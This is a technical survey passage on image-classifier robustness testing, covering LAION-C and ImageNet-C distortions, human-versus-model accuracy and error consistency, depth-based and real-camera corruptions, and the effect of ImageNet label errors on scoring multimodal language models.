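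The third piece of evidence is a feature distance, the Fréchet inception distance. A network turns every picture in two collections into a list of numbers. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the average lists and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ for the matrices describing how the numbers vary together, the distance is

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal. It is zero when the two collections have the same averages and the same variation. Using a CLIP image encoder, Li and colleagues found a distance from LAION of about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

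They give no distance for undistorted ImageNet pictures, so it is unclear how much of either figure comes from the distortions rather than ImageNet's choice of subjects. The measure also compares whole collections, so several thousand mosaics among hundreds of millions of pictures would barely change it, though they might be enough for a model to learn from. It also depends on CLIP's features, which probably change a great deal when CLIP can't recognize what a picture shows. Very heavy ordinary noise might therefore produce a large distance too, so this evidence is not independent of difficulty either.

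The most direct test would be to remove any similar pictures from the training data and retrain, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions. A cheaper one would compare models on distortions that people find equally hard. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, provide a suitable scale. They convert people's accuracies to log odds and compute

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{d}-\bar l_{u}}{s_{u}},$$

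where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_u$ are the averages on distorted and undistorted pictures and $s_u$ is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. If the averages were 1 and 3 (accuracies of about 73% and 95%) and the standard deviation 0.5, $\Delta$ would be −4. If models did worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C at the same $\Delta$, novelty would become a more likely explanation. That comparison would need human scores on ImageNet-C, which Li and colleagues did not collect.

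One comparison in the results does fit the claim that these distortions are new to web-trained models. Two vision transformers of similar size had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, at 85.5% and 85.4%. The first was trained on labelled ImageNet pictures from about 21,000 classes and scored 47.1% on LAION-C. The second was pretrained on two billion LAION pictures and scored 36.4%. If such distortions were common in web pictures, one would expect the second model to score higher. However, it also divides each picture into coarser patches, which may explain its lower score.

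### How much of the picture survives

The six distortions might damage a picture so badly that no classifier could identify it. To test this, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer trained on LAION and ImageNet and fine-tuned it on about 336,000 ImageNet training pictures distorted in these ways.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
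| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 47.7% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 14.3% |

The distorted pictures therefore still contain a good deal of information about the class, except in Stickers at level 5, where even the fine-tuned network scored not far above guessing. The low scores at that level are a poor measure of any model's robustness. If the 1,200 pieces land uniformly at random, well under 1% of the middle of the picture stays visible. Li and colleagues report that about 8% of the object remains, which is hard to reconcile with random placement.

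The figures for the two covering distortions are also uncertain. Averaging the published results for the five levels gives a rise from 45.4% to 61.0% on Stickers, which is much smaller than the gain in the table. On Geometric Shapes, the rise is from 12.3% to 90.2%, which is much larger than the table's. Fine-tuning helps in both versions, but the exact size of the gain is unclear.

The fine-tuned accuracy is a lower bound on the information available, because better training might extract more. Li and colleagues treat it as an upper bound that no ordinary model should be expected to reach, but another of their models, which was not fine-tuned on the distortions, scored 98.6% on the checkerboard, above the fine-tuned model's 97.8%.

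The experiment doesn't show that the object itself remains recognisable. A fine-tuned network could learn to identify a boat from patches of water around the stickers, and Li and colleagues think it probably used cues that people would not. The gains from fine-tuning also don't show general robustness, since networks trained on one distortion can fail on another, as Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018.

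To keep the distortions new, Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on them except for analysis. For some later uses, it is unclear whether this request has been followed. *Back to Source* (2026) uses the distortions to test a method that adapts to the test images as they arrive, so the model adjusts to the distortions during the test. It also takes its mosaic tiles and stickers from its own sample of 5,000 ImageNet pictures, so its images differ from the published ones.

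### The best people and the best models

For the human comparison, 19 students in a darkened room each classified 600 pictures, giving 11,400 trials. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Each student practised on other distortions first, then saw only two in the trials, with 300 pictures of each.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and published scores by distortion for 16 of them. The table compares the best of those 16 with the students, using scores averaged over the five levels.

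| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The top three rows are close to a draw. With 300 pictures, one person's score has a standard error of two to three points, and the best of about six people will usually have had some luck. The other three gaps, of 18 to 41 points, are far too large for that. No single model won everywhere, though. The best overall, a version of EVA, averaged 67.5%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. (The average of the best human scores is 55.2%, but it combines different people.)

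Training may explain part of the models' lead on covered objects, because some models learn by masked image modelling, filling in hidden patches of a picture. The four such models among the 16 scored between 34.6% and 53.4% on Stickers, and none of the other twelve passed 24.6%. The explanation is incomplete, because two of the four scored below 12% on Geometric Shapes, worse than a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues also suspect that models recognise some pictures from the background left between the stickers. Relying on the background would give correct answers here but would fail when an object is somewhere unusual, such as a boat in a driveway.

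The LAION-C paper presents these results as a shift to models outperforming people, but that shift had begun earlier. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or redrawn pictures, using 85,120 laboratory trials. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets, including noise, low contrast and rotation within the image plane. People were more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

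The largest gains came from training on larger datasets, of 14 million to 940 million pictures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues had already noted that CLIP had probably seen many greyscale and low-contrast pictures. LAION-C was motivated by the same concern, that web-trained models may have already seen the corruptions used to test them.

The 2021 study showed people each picture for a fifth of a second, then a pattern that interrupted further processing. People might have done better with more time, as they did with rotated objects. LAION-C gave participants more than ten times as long, so its results are stronger evidence that models can beat people on some distortions.

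### Why equal accuracy can hide different errors

Two viewers can be right equally often and still fail on different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to measure how much their errors overlap. It is the $\kappa$ from the tests with rotated objects, which is 0 when two viewers agree (both right or both wrong) only as often as expected by chance. Suppose each viewer is right on 95 of 100 pictures. If they miss the same five, $\kappa$ is 1. If they have no misses in common, they still agree on 90 pictures, but 90.5 would be expected by chance, so $\kappa$ is about −0.05.

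In the first results on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average $\kappa$ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the brain's, reached 0.711 with each other, so the feedback had not made CORnet-S's mistakes more human. Dodge and Karam had earlier found a fairly low correlation between people's and networks' errors under strong distortion. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture "bottle", while people spread their answers over the 16 classes.

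In the 2021 study, the more accurate models' errors were no more human-like than those of the other models on the 12 sets where models outperformed people. On the remaining five, accuracy correlated almost perfectly with error consistency, and CLIP came closest to people among the models trained on large collections.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data with confidence intervals in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. People still agreed with one another more than with any model, but most differences between models were too small to trust. Even with 400 pictures, a 95% interval for $\kappa$ can be 0.2 wide. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per viewer and accuracies of around 75%, because $\kappa$ is unreliable when a viewer is almost always right. When two viewers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the share of one viewer's results that the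 other would have to copy, answering independently on the rest, to produce the observed agreement.

Unequal accuracy limits how high $\kappa$ can be. On the luminance checkerboard, the best model was right on 98.6% of pictures and the average person on 53.1%. Even if that person also missed every picture the model missed, the two would both be right or both be wrong on only 54.5% of pictures, compared with 53.0% by chance, so $\kappa$ could not exceed about 0.03.

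Li and colleagues report $\kappa$ values between people and models ranging from 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another, and conclude that models use different strategies from people. But each picture got only one human answer, so these values can't be compared with agreement between people. They may also be inflated, because the calculation seems to pool all the intensity levels. Suppose two viewers are each right on 95% of easy pictures and 10% of hard ones, with unrelated errors within each group. With equal numbers of easy and hard pictures, $\kappa$ would be 0.72 just because both viewers find the hard pictures hard. The 45-point gap in accuracy on the checkerboard is clearer evidence that people and models process these pictures differently.

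Xu and colleagues reduced the pooling problem by sorting the conditions of the 2021 study by $\Delta$, their measure of human difficulty. CLIP and similar models were the most consistently human-like across moderate and severe distortion, but none agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Errors that differ from people's can be useful, since a person checking a classifier's answers will catch more mistakes if the two tend to fail on different pictures.

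## Whether synthetic corruptions predict failures in real cameras and weather

Real fog, darkness and camera shake affect a photograph as it is taken, but ImageNet-C imitates such conditions by editing finished photographs. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore may or may not carry over to a camera on a foggy road. How much that matters depends on how the developer plans to use the score.

### Three uses of a corruption score

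A developer might use a corruption score to rank models, predict a model's error rate in the field, or find the images the model is likely to misclassify. A test can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the others.

Suppose two classifiers see the same 100 street scenes, once with synthetic fog and once in real fog. Classifier A gets 60 right in synthetic fog and 85 in real fog, while B gets 50 and 80. The synthetic test ranks the two correctly but overestimates A's error rate, giving 40% instead of 15%. It also may not show which scenes A gets wrong in real fog, because those 15 could all be scenes A got right in synthetic fog. A different synthetic test might show which scenes each classifier tends to get wrong but rank the two incorrectly.

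Training methods ranked similarly on ImageNet-C's simulated blur and on real blurry photographs, but the size of their benefit differed.

### Corruptions that follow the depth of the scene

ImageNet-C's fog program mixes in a random cloud that ignores distance, so a tree may come out clearer than the car in front of it. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, wrote programs for 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. For fog they use a standard optical model,

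$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $R(x)$ is the clean picture at pixel $x$, $A$ is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera, $d(x)$ is the distance and $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog. If $\beta$ is 0.03 per metre, 74% of the light from a car 10 metres away gets through, 22% from one at 50 metres and 5% from a building at 100 metres.

Becker and colleagues warn that a system robust to one synthetic blur may still fail on blur with another cause. Poor focus, movement and smoothing by the camera's software can look alike, but focus blur varies with distance and motion blur depends on how long the shutter stays open. For focus blur, Kar and colleagues' program splits the scene into layers by distance and blurs each layer according to its distance from the point in focus. For motion blur, it turns the photograph into a cloud of points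 in space, moves a virtual camera past them and combines the views, so nearby objects smear more than distant ones.

ImageNet's photographs do not include distances from the camera, so the team estimated them with a network called MiDaS. To check how using estimates affected the results, they made two corrupted versions of 1,280 pictures from another collection, one using true distances and the other using estimated distances. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Moving the light source or hiding an object behind another requires a full 3D model of the scene, which a single photograph does not supply.

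On ImageNet, the depth-based corruptions and the original ones gave broadly similar results, with some differences. Training on adversarial noise beat AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two performed about equally on the depth-based corruptions. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much less on these than on ImageNet-C. A small lead on ImageNet-C can therefore disappear when the corruptions follow the geometry of the scene.

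It is less clear whether the new corruptions match real ones. Kar and colleagues had few labelled photographs of real corruptions, so they compared their focus blur with blur from Adobe After Effects, a commercial video-effects program, on 200 pictures. They ran a model that estimates which way each surface faces on both versions of the pictures, and its errors on the two had a correlation of 0.80. ImageNet-C's defocus blur matched After Effects less well. But software produced all of these blurs, so the comparison doesn't show how well any of them matches blur from a real camera lens.

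Making synthetic corruptions look like real ones would not show that they predict real failures either. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until certain image statistics fall within the range found in real bad weather. The paper notes that this does not test whether models would rank the same in real weather.

### Photographing screens and prints

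Another approach is to use a real camera and control everything around it. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, set up a screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps in a completely dark room. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes and photographed each one many times, with the lamps on and off. The result, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. (The letters stand for environment and sensor.)

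The team varied three camera settings. ISO is the sensor's sensitivity to light, and raising it brightens the picture but can add noise. A slower shutter lets in more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture also lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. The team took test photographs at three values of each setting, for 27 combinations, plus five shots with automatic settings. The brightest combination has about 160,000 times the exposure of the darkest, so some of the photographs lose most of their detail.

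The table shows top-1 accuracy over the 200 classes. OpenCLIP-h is a large CLIP model trained on two billion LAION images, and DINOv2-g is a predecessor of DINOv3.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic settings | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
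| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The choice of camera setting mattered as much as the choice of model. EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting beat OpenCLIP-h on automatic settings, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% at its five best settings and 4.5% at its five worst. An average over all 27 therefore depends heavily on how many unusable settings the designers included, and does not estimate accuracy for any particular camera.

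Automatic settings did surprisingly badly. Baek and colleagues attribute this to cameras choosing settings that make photos look good to people, not settings that help classifiers. The set-up may also have contributed, since a bright screen in a dark room can cause a light meter to misjudge the exposure. However, turning on the lamps raised ResNet-50's score only from 30.0% to 34.4%.

ImageNet-ES also gives mixed evidence on whether gains on ImageNet-C carry over to a camera. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned ResNet-50 on a small set of pictures with simple colour edits, then added DeepAugment and AugMix, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. The team presents this as contradicting earlier work on the two methods. However, in the table above, a ready-made ResNet-50 that used both methods scored 11 points higher than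 the ordinary ResNet-50 at the manual settings. That network is listed as pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which may explain part of its lead. A fall of 1.3 points after fine-tuning on about 1,000 pictures is weak evidence that the methods do harm.

Replacing half of the fine-tuning pictures with photographs from the dark room had a clearer effect. Without colour edits or other digital augmentation, it raised accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8% on ImageNet-ES and from 51.0% to 51.8% on ImageNet-C. The training and test photographs came from the same room, so the gain might be smaller with a different camera.

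Because a screen gives off its own light, unlike a chair or a dog, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed printed pictures in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. They used six lighting arrangements, with the same 27 combinations of manual settings and five automatic shots. This collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs of 1,000 pictures. Prints respond to room light more like ordinary objects do, but they are flat, so one part of a pictured object cannot cast a shadow on another. Neither collection includes weather or changes in pose.

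The same paper describes Lens, a method that uses these results. The camera takes several photographs at different settings, and the classifier keeps the one that gives the highest confidence. This can capture detail that the automatic settings would have lost and that robustness training could not recover.

### Rankings in real fog, snow and darkness

The most direct comparison for weather uses street scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The team tested them on Cityscapes pictures altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, which contains photographs of similar streets at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

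They scored each model by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two cover. The table shows the correlation between the models' synthetic and real scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
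| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The first two rows are good evidence that synthetic corruptions can help rank segmentation models. The last two show that a corruption may not predict performance in the real condition its name suggests. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The brightness result makes sense because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption lightens images, while night darkens them. Synthetic fog may have done worse because it adds a random cloud, while real fog hides the far end of a street most. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with the depth-based fog.

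The overall correlation of 0.759 means that synthetic scores account for only about 58% of the variation in real ones ($0.759^2\approx0.58$). The correlations do not adjust for scores on clean pictures, so part of the match probably comes from some models being better at segmentation in any weather. ImageNet classifiers may behave differently, because segmentation depends on finding the edges of objects as well as naming them.

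Agnihotri and colleagues write that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions. That goes further than their results, and elsewhere they limit the claim to "relative analysis", meaning comparisons between models. Correlation does not measure the gap between synthetic and real scores. If three models scored 50, 60 and 70 in synthetic fog and 20, 25 and 30 in real fog, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the synthetic scores would overstate real performance by 30 to 40 points.

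### From a ranking to an error rate

A developer needs some real results to calibrate synthetic scores before using them to predict real accuracy. Wei and colleagues tried this on the screen and print photographs. They fitted a formula to the real results of some groups of their 44 classifiers and used it to predict the accuracy of the other groups. They included only mild conditions, defined as camera and light settings at which the models averaged at least 40% accuracy.

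Predictions based only on the models' accuracy on clean pictures were off by an average of 4.87 percentage points on screens and 6.62 on prints. Adding the models' results on corrupted pictures and their confidence on clean pictures cut these errors to 2.69 and 3.03 points. The corruption results may not account for all of the improvement, but this is evidence that they can help forecast accuracy if other models have already been tested under the same real conditions, since the formula has to be fitted to real photographs.

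Other methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled real pictures. A simple one uses a confidence threshold. If a network is right on 76% of its held-out images, the developer finds the confidence level that 76% of those images exceed. If only 50% of the new pictures exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 50%. Another method measures how often different models agree, since models that often disagree cannot all be accurate.

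Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and true performance across models, and called a method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods out of ten |
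|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 4 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.973 | 5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| Camera traps in new places | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Waterbirds pictured on land | 0.219 | 0.473 | 1 |

The evidence only partly supports Yu and colleagues' conclusion that current methods work on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. Nine methods worked on the small corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, but only four worked on ImageNet-C, fewer than on ObjectNet. Nine also worked on NICO++, a collection of photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. The clearest failures came on collections with a shortcut in the training images. For example, a model that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them can be confidently wrong when they stand on land,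 so its confidence can't be used to predict the error.

A developer who validated one of these methods on corrupted images could therefore trust it in a hospital where it ranks less accurate models above more accurate ones. Most of the methods produce only a score that should rise with accuracy, so a high value in the table doesn't mean that a method estimates error rates accurately. It could rank every model correctly and still misestimate each one's accuracy by 20 points.

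### Finding the images that will fail

Wei and colleagues also tested whether corruptions can identify individual images at risk. This would help a team that has thousands of pictures but can afford to print and photograph only some of them. For each classifier, the researchers took the pictures it classified correctly when clean. They made 18 corrupted copies of each and averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class:

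$$U_i=\frac{1}{18}\sum_{c=1}^{18}p\big(y_i\mid c(x_i)\big).$$

A low $U_i$ marks picture $x_i$ as risky. The researchers then checked which pictures the classifier got wrong when the camera photographed them on a screen or in print. They compared $U_i$ with the simplest alternative, the classifier's confidence on the clean picture.

The table shows the share of all failures that fell within the riskiest 20% of pictures. A random 20% of pictures would contain about 20% of failures. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the probability that $U_i$ ranks a picture that failed as riskier than one that did not; chance is 0.5. Conditions are severe if average accuracy is from 20% to just under 40%, and extreme if it is below 20%.

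| Real conditions | Number | Pictures that failed | Failures found by corruptions | Found by clean confidence | AUROC for corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, mild | 44 | 17% | 67% | 58% | 0.854 |
| Screen, severe | 5 | 68% | 25% | 24% | 0.647 |
| Screen, extreme | 5 | 91% | 21% | 21% | 0.578 |
| Print, mild | 51 | 36% | 45% | 36% | 0.801 |
| Print, severe | 25 | 65% | 27% | 25% | 0.700 |
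| Print, extreme | 86 | 96% | 20% | 20% | 0.512 |

Under mild conditions, the corruptions predicted failures better than clean confidence did, by a useful margin. Suppose a classifier is right on 400 clean pictures and 67 of them fail when photographed from a screen. Testing 80 of the 400 would find about 45 of the failures if the pictures were chosen using corruptions, 39 using clean confidence and 13 at random. For each of the 44 classifiers, corruptions did better than clean confidence on average, for both screens and prints.

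The shares of failures found under harsher conditions are hard to interpret because they also depend on how many pictures fail. If 65% fail, testing a fifth of all pictures can find only about a third of the failures, even with a perfect ranking. AUROC does not have this limit, and by this measure the corruptions still ranked pictures fairly well under severe print conditions but close to chance under extreme ones. More than half of the print conditions were extreme, and the photographs taken under them may often have too little detail left for differences between the original pictures to matter.

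The benefit comes from each picture's own score. When the researchers gave each picture the score of another picture from the same class, AUROC under mild conditions fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 on screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 on prints. A developer therefore could not get the same result by marking whole classes as difficult.

It is less certain that the corruptions are useful because they resemble camera faults. The researchers also averaged over 18 mild edits, such as small shifts, rotations and zooms, and found 60% of the mild screen failures and 37% of the print failures this way. The corruptions did better, but they were stronger, causing errors on about 6% of pictures at severity 2 and 14% at severity 4, compared with 2% for the mild edits. Stronger shifts and rotations might have narrowed the gap.

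Fewer than 18 copies can be enough. Six corruptions chosen at random kept 81% of the average improvement over clean confidence on screens and 92% on prints, but a single badly chosen corruption could do worse than clean confidence on screens.

The method needs a clean, correctly labelled version of every picture, so it suits a team preparing a physical test from an existing collection. A car driving into fog has no clean picture of the scene ahead. Wei and colleagues did not test whether corrupting the foggy picture itself would show that the classifier is about to fail.

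## Corruption tests and label errors when the classifier is a multimodal language model

Ordinary classifiers rank ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but GPT-4o, Gemini and other multimodal language models reply in words. The tester must decide which class, if any, matches a reply such as "a small brown dog". The study of rotated objects avoided this problem by offering two names, and LAION-C by using only 16 classes. When all of ImageNet's classes are used, the scoring procedure alone can change a model's accuracy by 25 points.

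### Turning a reply into a class

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues compared three ways to classify images with a multimodal language model in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (March 2026). In the first, the model picks from four names, one of them correct. In the second, it picks from all 1,000 class names, which are listed in the prompt. In the third, it names the object freely, without a list. A text encoder then turns the reply and every class name into lists of numbers (embeddings), and the class name closest to the reply becomes the model's answer. CLIP doesn't need this step because it compares the picture directly with the class names.

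The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on 625 pictures, one per class, using ImageNet's original labels.

| Names offered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct one and three at random | 99.6% |
| The correct one and three that a strong classifier often confuses with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 | 74.7% |

The images and labels were the same each time, so the 25-point difference comes from the wrong answer options. Picking "beagle" is easy when the alternatives are a teapot, a pier and a trombone. A corruption test with random alternatives could therefore make almost any model look robust.

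Models also reply with names that are not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 26.8% of the 31,250 pictures in the main experiment, and GPT-4o for 5.3%. The tester can count such replies as wrong or match them to the nearest class name.

| Model | List, other names wrong | List, other names matched | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
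| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

InternVL3.5 is 21 points ahead of LLaVA-OneVision under the strict rule and three points behind it without a list. In their main comparison, Kisel and colleagues report each model's result under its best procedure, which slightly favours the language models over classifiers that they tested in only one way. Such differences in procedure explain much of the disagreement among earlier studies about whether multimodal models classify as well as CLIP.

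Matching a model's free-text answer to an ImageNet class name introduces its own errors. GPT-4o called one picture "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class. The picture's original label was "breakwater", and new annotators chose "albatross" and "mountain". Whether GPT-4o's answer counts as correct depends on which class name the text encoder places nearest to "seagull" and on which set of labels the tester uses.

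### Classification scores on ImageNet-C

Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, gave multimodal models the full list of classes and tested them on ImageNet-C pictures. The scores, from July 2025, are plain accuracies, so they can't be compared with an mCE. OpenCLIP-H is the large CLIP model from the dark-room camera tests.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept |
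|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H | 84.4% | 67.0% | 17.4 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 62.5% | 14.7 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 55.7% | 19.1 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 40.8% | 22.1 | 65% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5% | 38.9% | 16.6 | 70% |

GPT-4o lost slightly less accuracy than OpenCLIP-H by either measure but classified fewer of the corrupted images correctly. Results were almost the same on the depth-based corruptions of Kar and colleagues, where GPT-4o classified 61.1% of images correctly.

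Small differences in this table mean little. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored a point higher on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although ordinary classifiers score more than ten points lower on ImageNetV2. The team also put several pictures into each prompt to save money, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, did better with fewer pictures per prompt. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones, so the scores don't indicate how well a model from late 2026 would do.

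### ImageNet's labels and the 2026 reannotation

ImageNet-C keeps the original labels, so each wrong or ambiguous label in ImageNet carries over to 75 corrupted pictures. When a picture shows several objects, its label often reflects the search term used to find it rather than the most prominent object.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough count of ImageNet's label errors. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 validation pictures, drew boxes around the objects a viewer would notice at once, and rewrote class definitions as problems came up. By August 2026 they had found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the pictures show objects from more than one class. Some mistakes were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier",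 but others were subtle. The team corrected a "Saharan horned viper" to a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, after tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

If 12% of the labels are wrong, about 450,000 of ImageNet-C's 3.75 million pictures have a wrong label.

The next table excludes images with no valid class. The last column is the net drop in the number of errors divided by the number of errors under the original labels.

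| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Share of apparent errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 18% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 86.7% | 89.0% | 17% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | under 1% |

(GPT-5.4's scores look low beside GPT-4o's 76.4% because the earlier study left out most wild animals, which are hard to tell apart.)

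Part of the improvement comes from more lenient scoring, since a model is now marked correct if it gives any of a picture's valid labels. The published counts imply that at least a quarter of GPT-5.4's net gain came from pictures whose original label was correct, where the model had named something else in the picture. The annotators could also consult models' suggestions. In the earlier study, annotators who disagreed with GPT-4o on difficult pictures adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. The new labels may therefore slightly favour the answers language models give.

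EVA-02 hardly gained from the corrected labels because it had learned ImageNet's labelling habits in training. It named a correct class for about 1,400 of the 4,150 pictures that had a wrong label and a valid alternative. For its total to stay level, it must have lost credit on at least as many pictures by repeating the original annotators' wrong label. Its mistakes had therefore been counted as correct on about a third or more of these pictures.

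Kisel and colleagues concluded that much of the multimodal models' apparent weakness came from bad labels and flawed procedures. On the full validation set, correcting the labels closed only part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02, reducing EVA-02's lead from 18.8 points to 13.7.

Volkov and colleagues also estimated label errors in other collections, though not in ImageNet-C. They took pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer and checked how often that answer disagreed with the label. The rate was 5.3% on ImageNet with corrected labels and 9.0% on ObjectNet. They attribute the difference to wrong labels in ObjectNet, and estimate that there are at least 436 among its 18,574 pictures from classes shared with ImageNet. This assumes the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, which is doubtful because ObjectNet shows objects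 in unusual poses and rooms.

### How wrong labels shrink a lead

Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, a model's true accuracy is $a$, and the model never happens to give the wrong label. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over easy and hard pictures, its measured accuracy is

$$(1-\eta)\,a.$$

The table compares two pairs of models with $\eta$ at 10%.

| Pictures | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Fewer errors, in truth | Fewer errors, as measured |
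|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98% and 96% | 88.2% and 86.4% | 50% | 13% |
| Heavily corrupted | 40% and 30% | 36% and 27% | 14% | 12% |

On clean pictures, the better model makes half as many mistakes as the other, but wrong labels make it look only slightly better. On heavily corrupted pictures, wrong labels change the comparison very little because both models make so many real mistakes. In both cases, wrong labels shrink the gap in percentage points by a tenth.

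The example probably exaggerates the effect on clean pictures. Even with corrected labels, every model in the study scored below 47% on the mislabelled pictures, which means many of the answers counted as wrong on those pictures really were wrong.

Label errors matter most for strong models and mild corruptions. DINOv3's ImageNet-C score of 19.6 corresponds to an error rate of roughly 15 to 20%. Wrong labels could account for a good part of that, but not for much of ResNet-50's 61%. Between models as strong as DINOv3, a lead of one or two points may only mean that one model has learned more of ImageNet's labelling habits.

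### Answering questions about distorted pictures

Most recent corruption tests of multimodal models use multiple-choice questions about a picture rather than classification. A model can often answer these questions from the text alone, so its score may drop little when the picture is distorted because it was hardly using the picture.

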